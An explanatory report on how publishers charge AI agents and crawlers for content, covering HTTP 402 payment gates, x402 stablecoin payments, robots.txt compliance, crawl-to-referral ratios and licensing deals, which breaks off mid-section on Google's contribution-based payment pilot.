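# Paid content markets for AI agents and their effect on what agents believe

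## How AI agents get information and why publishers now charge for it

In paid content markets for AI agents, publishers and data owners charge for material that AI systems read. An agent is a language model that searches, reads and acts over several steps on a user's behalf. It depends on crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages to train a model, build a search index or answer a question immediately. For about thirty years, most websites let crawlers in for free because search engines sent human visitors back. That exchange is now failing, and large technology companies have begun to build replacements. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026), a working paper led from Microsoft Research, lists a marketplace from the network company Cloudflare, a payment system from Amazon's cloud business and a publisher marketplace that Microsoft announced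 in February 2026.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a parent asks an agent whether the maker of a child's car seat has recalled it. The agent turns the question into one or more search queries. A search service matches them against an index, a database of page contents that a crawler collected earlier, and returns a list of pages with titles and short extracts. The agent picks a few and requests each page from the publisher's server, much as a browser would. The page text goes into the model's context, the text the model works from as it writes, and the model writes an answer, usually with links. Fetching documents when a question is asked, so that the model can answer from them, is called retrieval (the industry also says "grounding"). Some agents then save notes. If the agent stores "the maker recalled this seat in March", it can repeat the claim weeks later without opening the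 page again.

Some search services return text they stored earlier, so the publisher's server receives no request when the parent asks a question.

A publisher can step in at two places along this path. It can turn the crawler away while the search service is building its index, so that the page never appears among the candidates and the agent has no sign that anything is missing. It can also refuse the request when the agent tries to fetch the page. Web servers attach a numeric status code to each reply: 200 accompanies the page itself, 403 means the server refuses, and 402 means "Payment Required". *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) describes a scheme for Cloudflare's customers in which the 402 reply carries a price and payment instructions, and the client pays and repeats the request with proof of payment. An agent that gets this reply knows that the source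 exists, and it has to pay, look elsewhere or answer without it. Payment can also happen separately from the fetch. A licence settles the terms before anyone asks a question, while Microsoft's marketplace is meant to pay afterwards, according to how much the content contributed.

Websites already refuse many requests from AI agents. *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) compiled figures for November 2026 from Radar, Cloudflare's public traffic statistics. ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, received a status code in the 400s for 61.9% of its requests. Those codes cover missing pages and rate limits as well as refusals. Six countries with unexplained traffic patterns raise the figure, but it is still 56.0% without them. For all AI bots, the figure was 23.1%. Radar does not show whether the site's owner chose the refusal or a security product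 applied it by default. In either case, the agent answers from the other pages it could open, which may not include the best source.

### Training, indexing and retrieval

The same page can serve an AI company in three different ways. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare announcement of July 2026, separate them by what the crawler's operator does with the content:

- In training, the company uses the text to adjust the numerical weights of a model.
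- In search, it stores the text in an index so that it can answer later queries.
- In agent use, software fetches the page in real time to finish a job for a person who is often waiting.

Only training has a lasting effect on the model. Text that an agent fetches for one answer is gone when the task ends, unless the agent saves it to memory. Lee and Becker call training data "permanently absorbed", which is broadly right, though a trained model doesn't store a separate copy of each article and may fail to reproduce details from it. A search company can delete an article from its index, but nobody can reliably remove one from a trained model, so the publisher can only hope that the next model is trained without it.

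OpenAI uses separate crawlers for different purposes. According to its documentation, GPTBot collects training material, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages in response to users' requests. A site can allow one and refuse another. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search, so the separation depends partly on OpenAI's promise about how it uses the pages.

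Google's crawler is harder for sites to refuse. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain that Google uses one crawler to gather material for both search and its AI products. They put Google's share of referral traffic at about 88%, so few sites can risk blocking that crawler. They write for Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling crawlers, and they don't mention Google-Extended, which lets a site opt out of training and grounding for Google's Gemini models. But Elbeyoglu points out that opting out this way does not remove the site from AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's results, so the complaint still applies to those summaries.

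According to Radar figures that Elbeyoglu downloaded on 1 December 2026, training made up 41.5% of AI-bot requests in November, down from a peak of 52.6% in June. Search rose from 2.6% in January to 11.6% in November, when fetches on a user's instruction made up 3.6%. Another 42.3% came from crawlers with mixed purposes, including Google's, so the true split between uses is unknown.

These uses affect what an agent believes. A belief here is a claim that an agent will state or act on, whether it comes from training, retrieved text or stored memory. The word implies no view about consciousness. A model whose training ended before the recall may still believe that the car seat is safe. The recall notice can correct that belief if the agent finds the notice and can open it. A paid source is one that the agent or its operator may read only after payment or under a licence, and a free source is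 one that any agent may read without either. A newspaper article that anyone with a browser can read alongside advertisements is still a paid source if the newspaper charges agents to read it.

### The bargain that agents break

Publishers used to welcome crawlers because a search engine showed little more than a title, so readers had to click through for the content, as Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*. Publishers could then earn money from the visit through advertising, subscriptions or online sales. Mobius and colleagues describe the clicks as payment to publishers, in an arrangement that also profited the search engine.

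An agent provides none of this revenue because it doesn't see advertisements and, as Lohe and colleagues observe, doesn't need a monthly subscription to a site from which it needs only one page. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that an agent often completes a whole task, such as booking a flight, without the person visiting the sites it used. The publisher pays to produce and serve the page and gets at most a link in an answer.

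The best direct evidence on clicks concerns people reading AI summaries, an earlier and simpler case than agents. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

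Summaries may not account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%, because Google shows them more often for long queries and for questions. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, against 53% of searches with ten words or more. Someone who types a full question may want only a fact, and might have clicked less even without a summary. Pew's researchers also reconstructed the result pages by rerunning the searches in April, so some users may have seen something different. The 1% figure doesn't depend on a comparison group, however, and it shows that the links publishers receive as credit in these summaries bring them very few readers.

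### Crawls per visitor

Publishers and their suppliers now track the exchange with one number, the crawl-to-referral ratio. Belson and Rhea give Cloudflare's method:

crawl-to-referral ratio = (HTML pages requested by a company's crawlers) ÷ (HTML page visits whose Referer header names that company)

The Referer header is a line that a browser sends to a site to show where a click came from. A ratio of 500:1 means that 500 pages were fetched for each visitor Cloudflare could trace. Cloudflare measured the most recent figures, for November 2026, across its network. Elbeyoglu, whose company SEOmator sells search-visibility tools, published them.

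| Operator | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111:1 | 295:1 | 4,512:1 |
| OpenAI | 1,308:1 | 255:1 | 1,493:1 |
| Anthropic | 47,778:1 | 1,913:1 | 486:1 |
| Microsoft | 35:1 | 35:1 | 37:1 |
| Google | 3.7:1 | 3.8:1 | 3.7:1 |

AI companies thus take far more pages per visitor than Google does, but the ratios swing so much within a single year that any one entry should be read with caution. Anthropic's ratio fell 98-fold because more visits named claude.ai as their origin, while its training crawler's share of AI-bot requests barely changed. Elbeyoglu says the data cannot show whether Claude sent more readers or its links began to carry the header more often. On SEOmator's own site, 656 of 1,308 visits tagged as coming from ChatGPT carried the header in September, but only 1 of 1,241 did in November. If the same happened on other sites, OpenAI's November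 ratio is considerably overstated. Visits from phone and desktop apps often lack the header too.

*Crawl to referral ratio*, an explainer from the marketing trade publication PPC Land, concludes that a published ratio is an upper bound on the real one. That would follow if Cloudflare counted every crawl, but when a crawler hides its operator, its crawls are left out of that operator's count, which lowers the published ratio. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding its identity in this way in August 2025. PPC Land's stronger objection is that the ratio combines all of an operator's crawlers, including training crawlers, which cannot send visitors to websites.

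Outdated ratios of pages crawled to referrals are still cited. In 2026, Bandara and colleagues cited 73,000 pages per referral for Anthropic, a figure from mid-2025. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in May 2025 that Google's ratio had worsened from 2:1 a decade earlier to 15:1, but PPC Land reports that Cloudflare's own table gave 5.4:1 for that July. Cloudflare has never reconciled the two series. Google's low and steady ratio also doesn't reflect the loss that Pew measured, because a search engine can crawl as before and remain the web's largest source of visitors while satisfying many more readers on its own page.

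### What robots.txt can and cannot do

The oldest means by which a site can address crawlers is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of the site. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. The file names crawlers and lists which parts of the site each may fetch. Search Engine World gives an example for a publisher that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers but refuses to supply training material:

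```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. A well-behaved crawler reads this file first and skips the pages the rules disallow. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, and RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the text of the standard, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". In August 2026, TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land.

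Agent operators also dispute that robots.txt covers their agents at all. OpenAI's documentation says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, since a user starts each fetch. PPC Land's *openai revises chatgpt crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that an earlier version listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that followed the rules. One argument for the exemption is that a person may open a page in a browser without consulting robots.txt. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should inherit the access rights of the human it represents, with limits on how fast it makes requests. But publishers gave people open access in exchange for their attention, which the publishers sold, and they don't get that attention when an agent visits instead. Bandara and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they want agents to inherit the human's economic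 obligations as well.

A newer signal covers training but, with one exception, not retrieval, which agents depend on. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, published on 30 October 2026, OpenAI committed to honouring a shared robots.txt entry that lets a site refuse training by all participating companies at once. OpenAI called the effort voluntary and expected to implement it "in the coming months". *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic support it too. The entry applies to a use of content rather than to a named crawler, and TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that it does not control whether bots can fetch the page. Google's version is the exception because it will also cover grounding in Gemini.

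### Allow, block or charge

A publisher can let agents read its site. This is clearly the right choice for a government office or a car-seat maker with a recall notice, because they want the information to spread and don't depend on page views. Elbeyoglu recommends that sites in general admit search crawlers and user-driven fetchers in order to be cited. A newspaper that depends on advertising gains less from citations, because hardly anyone clicks them.

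A publisher can block AI crawlers and agents. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so reliable blocking requires refusing requests at the server or at a network in front of it. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, for sites newly joining its network, it would by default block training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements while still admitting search crawlers. Blocking protects a publisher's content but keeps it out of AI answers, and a site that blocks Google's combined search and AI crawler also risks losing ordinary search visitors.

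A publisher can also charge for access, but only if it can block crawlers, since no operator has to pay for a page that its crawler can fetch anyway. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue that publishers are losing. Most of these contracts are negotiated individually, which suits a large news group better than a small site selling an agent one-time access to a single page. Such small sales were long impractical because, as Lohe and colleagues put it, below a certain price "collecting the payment cost more than the payment was worth".

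## How a machine pays for a single page

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare opened Pay Per Crawl to a limited group of customers. A publisher in the scheme sets one price per request for its whole site, then decides for each crawler whether to let it in free, charge it or block it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the messages that follow. Suppose a consumer magazine charges two cents a page, and a crawler wants its list of recalled car seats:

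```
GET /recalled-car-seats

402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.02

GET /recalled-car-seats
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.02

200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.02
```

The lines that begin with "crawler-" are headers, labelled fields that travel with a request or reply but don't appear on the page. The first request contains no offer, so Cloudflare returns the 402 status and the price instead of the page. The crawler agrees to pay by repeating the request with that price in the crawler-exact-price header. Cloudflare then delivers the page with a record of the charge.

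A crawler can skip the first round by stating a maximum price in its first request. If that request includes "crawler-max-price: USD 0.05", the crawler receives the page immediately and owes the magazine's price of two cents, not five. If its maximum is one cent, it receives the 402 reply.

Cloudflare records each charge during this exchange, then later bills the crawler's operator and pays the publisher. Operators in the trial pay a single sum at the end of each day by credit card or bank account, according to Allen, Whiteside and colleagues in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. Both sides therefore need a Cloudflare account with payment details. If a publisher chooses "charge" for a crawler whose operator has no such account, the crawler is in effect blocked, but the reply shows that access is for sale. Cloudflare's sign-up page still described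 Pay Per Crawl as a private beta in July 2026.

### How a crawler proves its identity

Cloudflare must know who sent a request to bill the right operator. Crawlers traditionally identify themselves in a header called User-Agent, but any program can put another crawler's name there, such as "GPTBot". Pay Per Crawl instead uses Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that identifies crawlers by a cryptographic signature.

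The operator generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, publishes the public key at a web address and registers that address with Cloudflare. The crawler signs every request with the private key, and the signature covers, among other things, the target site's domain. Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key. Only someone who holds the private key could have produced a match. The signature also expires, after one hour in Cloudflare's example, and contains a random value meant for a single use. Someone who intercepts a signed request therefore can't keep reusing it or send it to a different site.

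A valid signature shows which operator sent the request, but not which person the agent is working for or whether a page fetched for one answer will later be used as training data.

A site has to rely on weaker clues for unsigned requests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recognises more than 650 types of AI bots and agents and sorts them into two tiers. A bot is verified if it signs its requests with Web Bot Auth or sends them from network addresses its operator has documented. It is unverified if AWS recognises it only from its declared name, its behaviour and the reputation of its address. A site can charge the two tiers different prices, or block the unverified one. Digiday reports that some bots disguise themselves as human visitors to get past detection, and neither option works on those that succeed.

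### Paying without an account

An agent that finds an unfamiliar site during a task can't easily open an account there. With x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, the agent doesn't need an account because the payment serves as its credential (Lohe et al.).

Mohanadasan (2026), in *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, tried this on a personal website and watched Claude, Anthropic's model, pay for an article. The site's own explanation, *Pay per crawl, live*, sets out five steps:

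1. The agent requests the article.
2. The server replies with status 402 and a PAYMENT-REQUIRED header, which gives the price, the type of money, the payment network and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent and repeats the request with that authorisation in a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header.
4. A facilitator, a separate service that handles payments for the seller, verifies the authorisation and carries out the transfer.
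5. The server sends the article with a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header that confirms the transfer.

The experiment used test money with no value, but real payments follow the same steps. They are usually made in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one US dollar). Most move over Base, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions) that Coinbase developed. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's transaction fee, so neither the buyer nor the seller has to.

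Stablecoin fees are low enough to make such small payments practical. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer puts stablecoins into the agent's wallet and the agent spends them without asking for approval each time. Allen and colleagues note that a developer can also require a person to confirm each payment.

The handshake doesn't depend on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues propose a deferred version in which the agent signs a commitment to pay, receives the page, and settles later by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. They want it partly because the delay leaves time for disputes, and partly because a crawler's operator would rather have one bill than many tiny ones. Another protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, also accepts cards. According to Cloudflare, agents that use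 it can buy from existing x402 sellers.

### Cloudflare's and Amazon's payment gates

Mohanadasan had to build a paywall, but Cloudflare and Amazon now sell one to customers who already route their web traffic through the companies' networks. Both companies check payment on those networks, before a request reaches the publisher's server.

Cloudflare announced its Monetization Gateway in July 2026. Pay Per Crawl charges crawlers for content, while the Gateway can charge any caller for a web page, a dataset, an API (an interface programs use to request data or services) or a tool offered through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the Gateway entered a closed beta for buyers and sellers in the United States on 30 September, and that Cloudflare plans a wide release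 by early 2027.

*Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026), a post on the Czech developer blog VAR/LOG/CZ, describes the settings. A seller can charge everyone who requests an address or only verified bots, so that people still read for free. The price can be fixed or vary with the work involved. If it varies, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller's server reports how much of it the request used. Cloudflare's documentation sets a minimum of $0.001 and a maximum of $100 per request. As of October 2026, Cloudflare had not stated what fee it would take.

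The Gateway's first users sell data and online services rather than journalism. They include Ceramic.ai, which charges a fixed price per web search, and Stocktwits, which sells data on investors' opinions of shares. API2PDF, a document-conversion service, used to require registration and, after the first month, a payment card. Cloudflare says more than half of API2PDF's prospective customers gave up because of these requirements. An agent can now buy a single conversion on the spot.

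Articles fit this model less well, because a company can fetch an article once and use it many times. If a search service stores the magazine's recall list, it can answer thousands of parents' questions from a single two-cent request. For such content, Cloudflare directs publishers to a separate product, Pay Per Use, which charges for each use instead of each fetch. VAR/LOG/CZ concludes that the Gateway is the wrong way for an ordinary blog or news site to earn money from AI crawlers.

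Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched its version in June 2026 as part of its web firewall. Publishers can vary the price by site section, bot type and verification tier. Payments go straight to the publisher's wallet in USDC, and AWS takes no share. According to AWS (2026), its 402 reply also carries licence terms, so an agent's software can receive the permitted uses along with the price.

According to AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works*, the firewall first checks that the agent's authorisation is valid and that its wallet holds enough money. It then fetches the page from the publisher's server, completes the payment, and delivers the page. Because payment comes after the fetch, the agent pays nothing if the publisher's server returns an error. An authorisation works only once, but an agent that attaches an identifier to its payment can retry a failed request for up to 15 minutes without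 paying twice.

Few prices for pages are public. Cloudflare's 2025 announcement of Pay Per Crawl has "USD XX.XX" where the price would go. Firecrawl, which agents already use, charges $0.01 per query to extract text from websites, according to *The honest number behind AI agent payments* by a16z crypto, an investor in cryptocurrency companies. Lohe and colleagues give "a few cents" as an example of what a seller might charge for a web search. These figures suggest prices of cents per request, but most of them come from software services, and a newspaper may price an exclusive report quite differently.

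### What a payment proves

A completed x402 exchange proves that the agent authorised a payment and that the money moved, but not that the page is true or complete. AWS's software completes the payment when the publisher's server returns a success code, and a server can return that code with an empty page or a recall list that is two years out of date.

The buyer has little recourse after paying. Lohe and colleagues count "zero chargebacks" among the advantages of stablecoins, but this benefits the seller. A parent who pays by card can ask the card company to reverse a charge, while an agent that has paid two cents in USDC for a useless page can only ask the seller for a refund. The loss of two cents is trivial, but the agent could do greater harm if it relies on the outdated list and tells the parent that the seat is safe.

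Delivery isn't guaranteed either. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) points out that the agent cannot verify that the facilitator is working correctly, and identifies attacks at stages from the search for a seller to the delivery of the page.

A receipt also doesn't show that the agent got the same page a person would have seen. A site that charges only machines has to separate them from people before it replies. Mohanadasan's test site does this openly, showing people an explanation of the experiment and sending agents a bill. A dishonest seller could use the same sorting to give agents different text. Web Bot Auth wouldn't reveal this, because it identifies the buyer but doesn't check what the seller sends back.

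A payment receipt alone gives an agent no reason to believe the page. Anyone with a website and a wallet can charge two cents for a page, so an agent that treated payment as evidence of accuracy would be easy to exploit.

### Terms without a gate

Publishers can also state their licensing terms without a system for collecting payment. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard launched in September 2025, lets a publisher add machine-readable terms to its robots.txt file. The nonprofit RSL Collective manages the standard. Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format for news feeds, co-founded the collective with Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com. Yahoo and Medium were among the first companies to take part.

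RSL adds a third option to the usual "allow" and "disallow" in robots.txt: publishers can allow access on stated terms. It is meant chiefly for companies that collect training data, and it lets willing buyers find the terms without contacting each publisher. But RSL is as easy to ignore as the rest of robots.txt, whereas a server with a 402 gate withholds the page until it receives a valid payment authorisation.

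The two approaches can work together, since a publisher using a gate needs a way to state what the buyer is paying for. The amount alone doesn't show whether a two-cent payment might cover one answer to one user or permanent use in training. Even when the terms are stated, the gate enforces only the payment. Once the crawler has the text, the publisher has to rely on the operator to honor the terms or on a court to enforce them.

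### Crawlers that ignore the rules

Data on robots.txt give some idea of how many operators would respect unenforced terms. Most of the figures come from TollBit, whose business benefits if publishers worry about unpaid crawling. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier 3.3%. Digiday reports that, according to TollBit, 30% of AI bot scrapes did so in the fourth quarter, with ChatGPT having the highest rate at 42%.

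The most recent measurement, for the first half of 2026, is the European figure of about 15% mentioned earlier. It covers only one region and only programs that fetch pages for agents and assistants, so it isn't evidence that compliance has improved since late 2025. PPC Land also notes that TollBit counted identified agents, so the total excludes bots that passed as people.

Part of the 15% comes from OpenAI's exception to robots.txt for pages that ChatGPT opens at a user's request. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* attributes most of ChatGPT's violations to this exception. Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. A publisher that disallows both companies' bots may therefore find its pages in ChatGPT's answers but not in Claude's, although neither company has paid.

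Many sites have responded by blocking or redirecting AI bots. TollBit counted a 336% increase in such sites over the year to mid-2025. Hits on TollBit's own paywall also rose by around 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025. A hit means that a bot reached the paywall, whether or not it paid.

### How much agents have paid

Cloudflare's announcements of Pay Per Crawl in 2025 and the Gateway in July 2026 don't include the number of paid requests or the revenue. Allen and colleagues report that sites on Cloudflare's network send more than a billion 402 replies a day, but these are demands for payment, and the bots often don't respond.

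x402 payments are easier to count because the blockchain records each one publicly. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, found more than 138 million on Base by the third quarter of 2026, as Grigera Naón reports. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. Taken at face value, these numbers describe a busy market in small purchases.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* why x402 payment totals shouldn't be taken at face value. They examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, based on shared sources of funding and patterns in wallet addresses, then checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the payer's group.

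- In 21.2% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a completely closed group. The researchers call these fictitious.
- Another 63.8% stayed within a linked group that was not completely closed.
- Only 15.0% reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another funder split $10,000 among 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single operator's address. About 98% of the money that reached this address went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues argue convincingly that internal transfers aren't evidence of adoption. They don't claim that every such group is a fraud, since a company that manages its customers' wallets could produce a similar pattern through internal bookkeeping. Inflating the count is also cheap,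 because the transaction fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, and the facilitators paid them.

Real trade made up at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million, because the rest was provably fictitious. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently independent payer to a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers. The true amount could be anywhere between these two figures, because a legitimate seller doesn't have to appear in the catalogue. The catalogue consists mostly of duplicates and inactive listings. Its 25,163 entries led to 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever received $10 or more. Of the 910 websites behind the entries, 52% still replied with a demand for payment when contacted.

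Chainalysis counted payments on the same blockchain over an overlapping period and reached a similar total, so most of the small payments it counted are probably internal transfers too. If so, the 87% figure is weak evidence of what independent buyers pay.

Even a genuine purchase may not come from an agent, because an ordinary script that runs every hour leaves the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to separate agents' purchases from scripts' for TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company. The data covered 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, made on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents.

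Hodge estimates agents' monthly spending in 2026 at only about $5,000 to $11,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. In both tests, Hodge looks for small payments of varying size, assuming that an agent tries different services while a script repeats the same purchase. Hodge concedes that this would miss an agent that keeps buying from one seller at a fixed price, as an agent that regularly consults one newspaper would.

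None of these counts separates out payments for reading web pages. Hodge sorts the identifiable sellers into AI services, financial services, data and developer tools, and speculative cryptocurrency tokens, with no category for publishers. The amount agents have paid publishers through per-request charges is therefore unknown, but it cannot have been a large share of total payments through x402.

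## Licensing deals, content marketplaces and data feeds

The largest sums in this market come from contracts that AI companies sign before any agent requests a page. In November 2026, Prebid, an organisation best known for its advertising auction software, published a guide to how AI companies pay publishers. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amounts range from $0.001 for one page, the lowest price a site can set in Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, to $50 million a year for a contract with a large news group. At the lowest price, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to match the largest contract.

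The guide sorts payments into four models according to what triggers the charge:

- With pay per access, the charge falls on each fetch, as in Pay Per Crawl.
- With pay per use, the AI company pays each time it uses the content in a permitted way, such as summarising or displaying it.
- With a revenue share, an AI product divides part of its income among publishers by its own measure of what each contributed.
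- With a direct deal, the publisher and the AI company sign their own contract, and nobody stands between them.

The main alternatives to charging per fetch also differ in who holds the usage records and who decides the amount:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Unit | Who sees the usage data | Who decides the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-fee licence | AI company | A period of access | Mainly the AI company | Both sides, by negotiation |
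| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace | AI company | Value delivered in answers | Microsoft, which reports to publishers | Still under test |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | AI company | Each permitted use | The buyer or an intermediary | An agreed price, multiplied by the count |
| Google's contribution pilot | Google | A "significant" contribution to an answer | Google | Google |
| Index, from the web-search company Parallel | Parallel | Estimated contribution to an agent's task | Parallel, which shows site owners a summary | Parallel's formula |
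| Professional data feed | Usually the user's employer | A subscription | The data provider | Both sides, by contract |

### Fixed-fee licences

Under a fixed-fee licence, the AI company pays an agreed sum regardless of how much its software reads. A well-known example is OpenAI's contract with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Sun*. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), OpenAI may display News Corp's journalism in answers and use it to enhance its products. The licence covers new and archived articles, but not content from News Corp's other businesses.

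Few contracts have public figures. These four do:

| Buyer and publisher | Reported payment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | $250 million over five years | May 2024 |
| OpenAI and People Inc. | At least $16 million a year | May 2024 |
| Amazon and The New York Times | About $20 million a year | May 2025 |
| Meta and News Corp | Up to $50 million a year for three years | March 2026 |

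The first three sums come from Price (2026), *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, and the fourth from Davies (2026), *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. They are hard to compare. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* finds that most contracts combine a fixed payment with one that varies with use, so People Inc.'s $16 million is a minimum. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, notes that many contracts also let the publisher build products with the AI company's technology. The reported value of a deal may therefore not all be cash.

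Other recent contracts have no public price. Meta signed seven in December 2025, with publishers including CNN and Fox News, and another with Condé Nast in 2026. Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express* in Britain, based on usage. Google's first AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, extended existing partnerships, and Google did not call them licences. In October 2026, CNN gave Google expanded rights to its content in return for payment, according to *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (Sicurella, 2026). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first paid a news publisher in November 2026, when it signed with the Associated Press.

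People Inc.'s innovation chief, Jon Roberts, describes its contract with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Reading one more article under such a contract costs Meta nothing, whereas with per-request pricing it would pay for each page. An AI company that wants to save money therefore has a reason to send its agents to publishers it has already paid, even if another publisher has better information about, say, car seats.

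Newer contracts increasingly cover retrieval instead of training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) presents the work of Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September 2026 and sees training rights becoming less common in them. Price offers a plausible reason: AI companies have already trained on large amounts of publishers' work, so the two sides negotiate over future access, which publishers can still withhold. Publishers need to go to court to get paid for articles already used in training.

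A licence doesn't guarantee that AI products will send a publisher readers. Price cites TollBit data in which the click-through rate from AI products fell during 2025 from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with licences and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. Licensed publishers still had a higher rate, but they tend to be famous brands that people might click on anyway.

### Paying for use

Microsoft launched its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026 so that publishers would not each have to negotiate with every AI company. Under the plan in Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), publishers define how buyers may use their content, and AI companies license it for particular kinds of question. Publishers then receive usage reports and payment for "delivered value".

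Microsoft had not yet decided how to measure that value. In Digiday's interview *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar contrasts a person who only wants a sports score with one who faces an important decision and needs an irreplaceable source. A buyer should be willing to pay much more in the second case, but buyers also need to predict their bills, which favours simpler pricing. Microsoft negotiated individually with the pilot's publishers and planned a standard contract for later ones. A publisher that already has a licence with an AI company can use the marketplace just to deliver the content.

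The marketplace is meant to sell more than news. Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* lists maps, product catalogues and health information as possible goods, and reports that Microsoft will charge a technology fee but take no share of each sale. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer. Microsoft runs the market, measures how buyers use the content and buys content itself, so publishers have reason to want an outside audit of the usage reports. In February 2026, Amazon was planning its own marketplace, according to MediaPost.

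*Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) notes that Cloudflare offers Pay Per Use alongside Pay Per Crawl. If a search service fetches the consumer magazine's recall list once and uses it in 10,000 answers, the magazine earns a tenth of a cent at $0.001 per fetch, but $10 at $0.001 per use. Anthony Katsur of the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, prefers payment per use for this reason. He says in AdExchanger's *Behind the IAB Tech Lab's New Initiative to Deal With AI Scraping* that pay per query "scales" and pay per crawl "does not."

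Payment per fetch, however, is easier to check than payment per use. The magazine's server, or the network in front of it, records every request, so the magazine can compare the bill with its logs. The magazine cannot see answers that appear in someone else's app, so it has to trust the buyer or an intermediary to count uses.

### Paying for estimated contribution

Google's scheme requires more trust from publishers because it pays them when Google's own systems judge that their content contributed "significantly" to an answer. Davies and Guaglione (2026) revealed in September, in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, that Google had been quietly testing the scheme. It covers the Gemini assistant, AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

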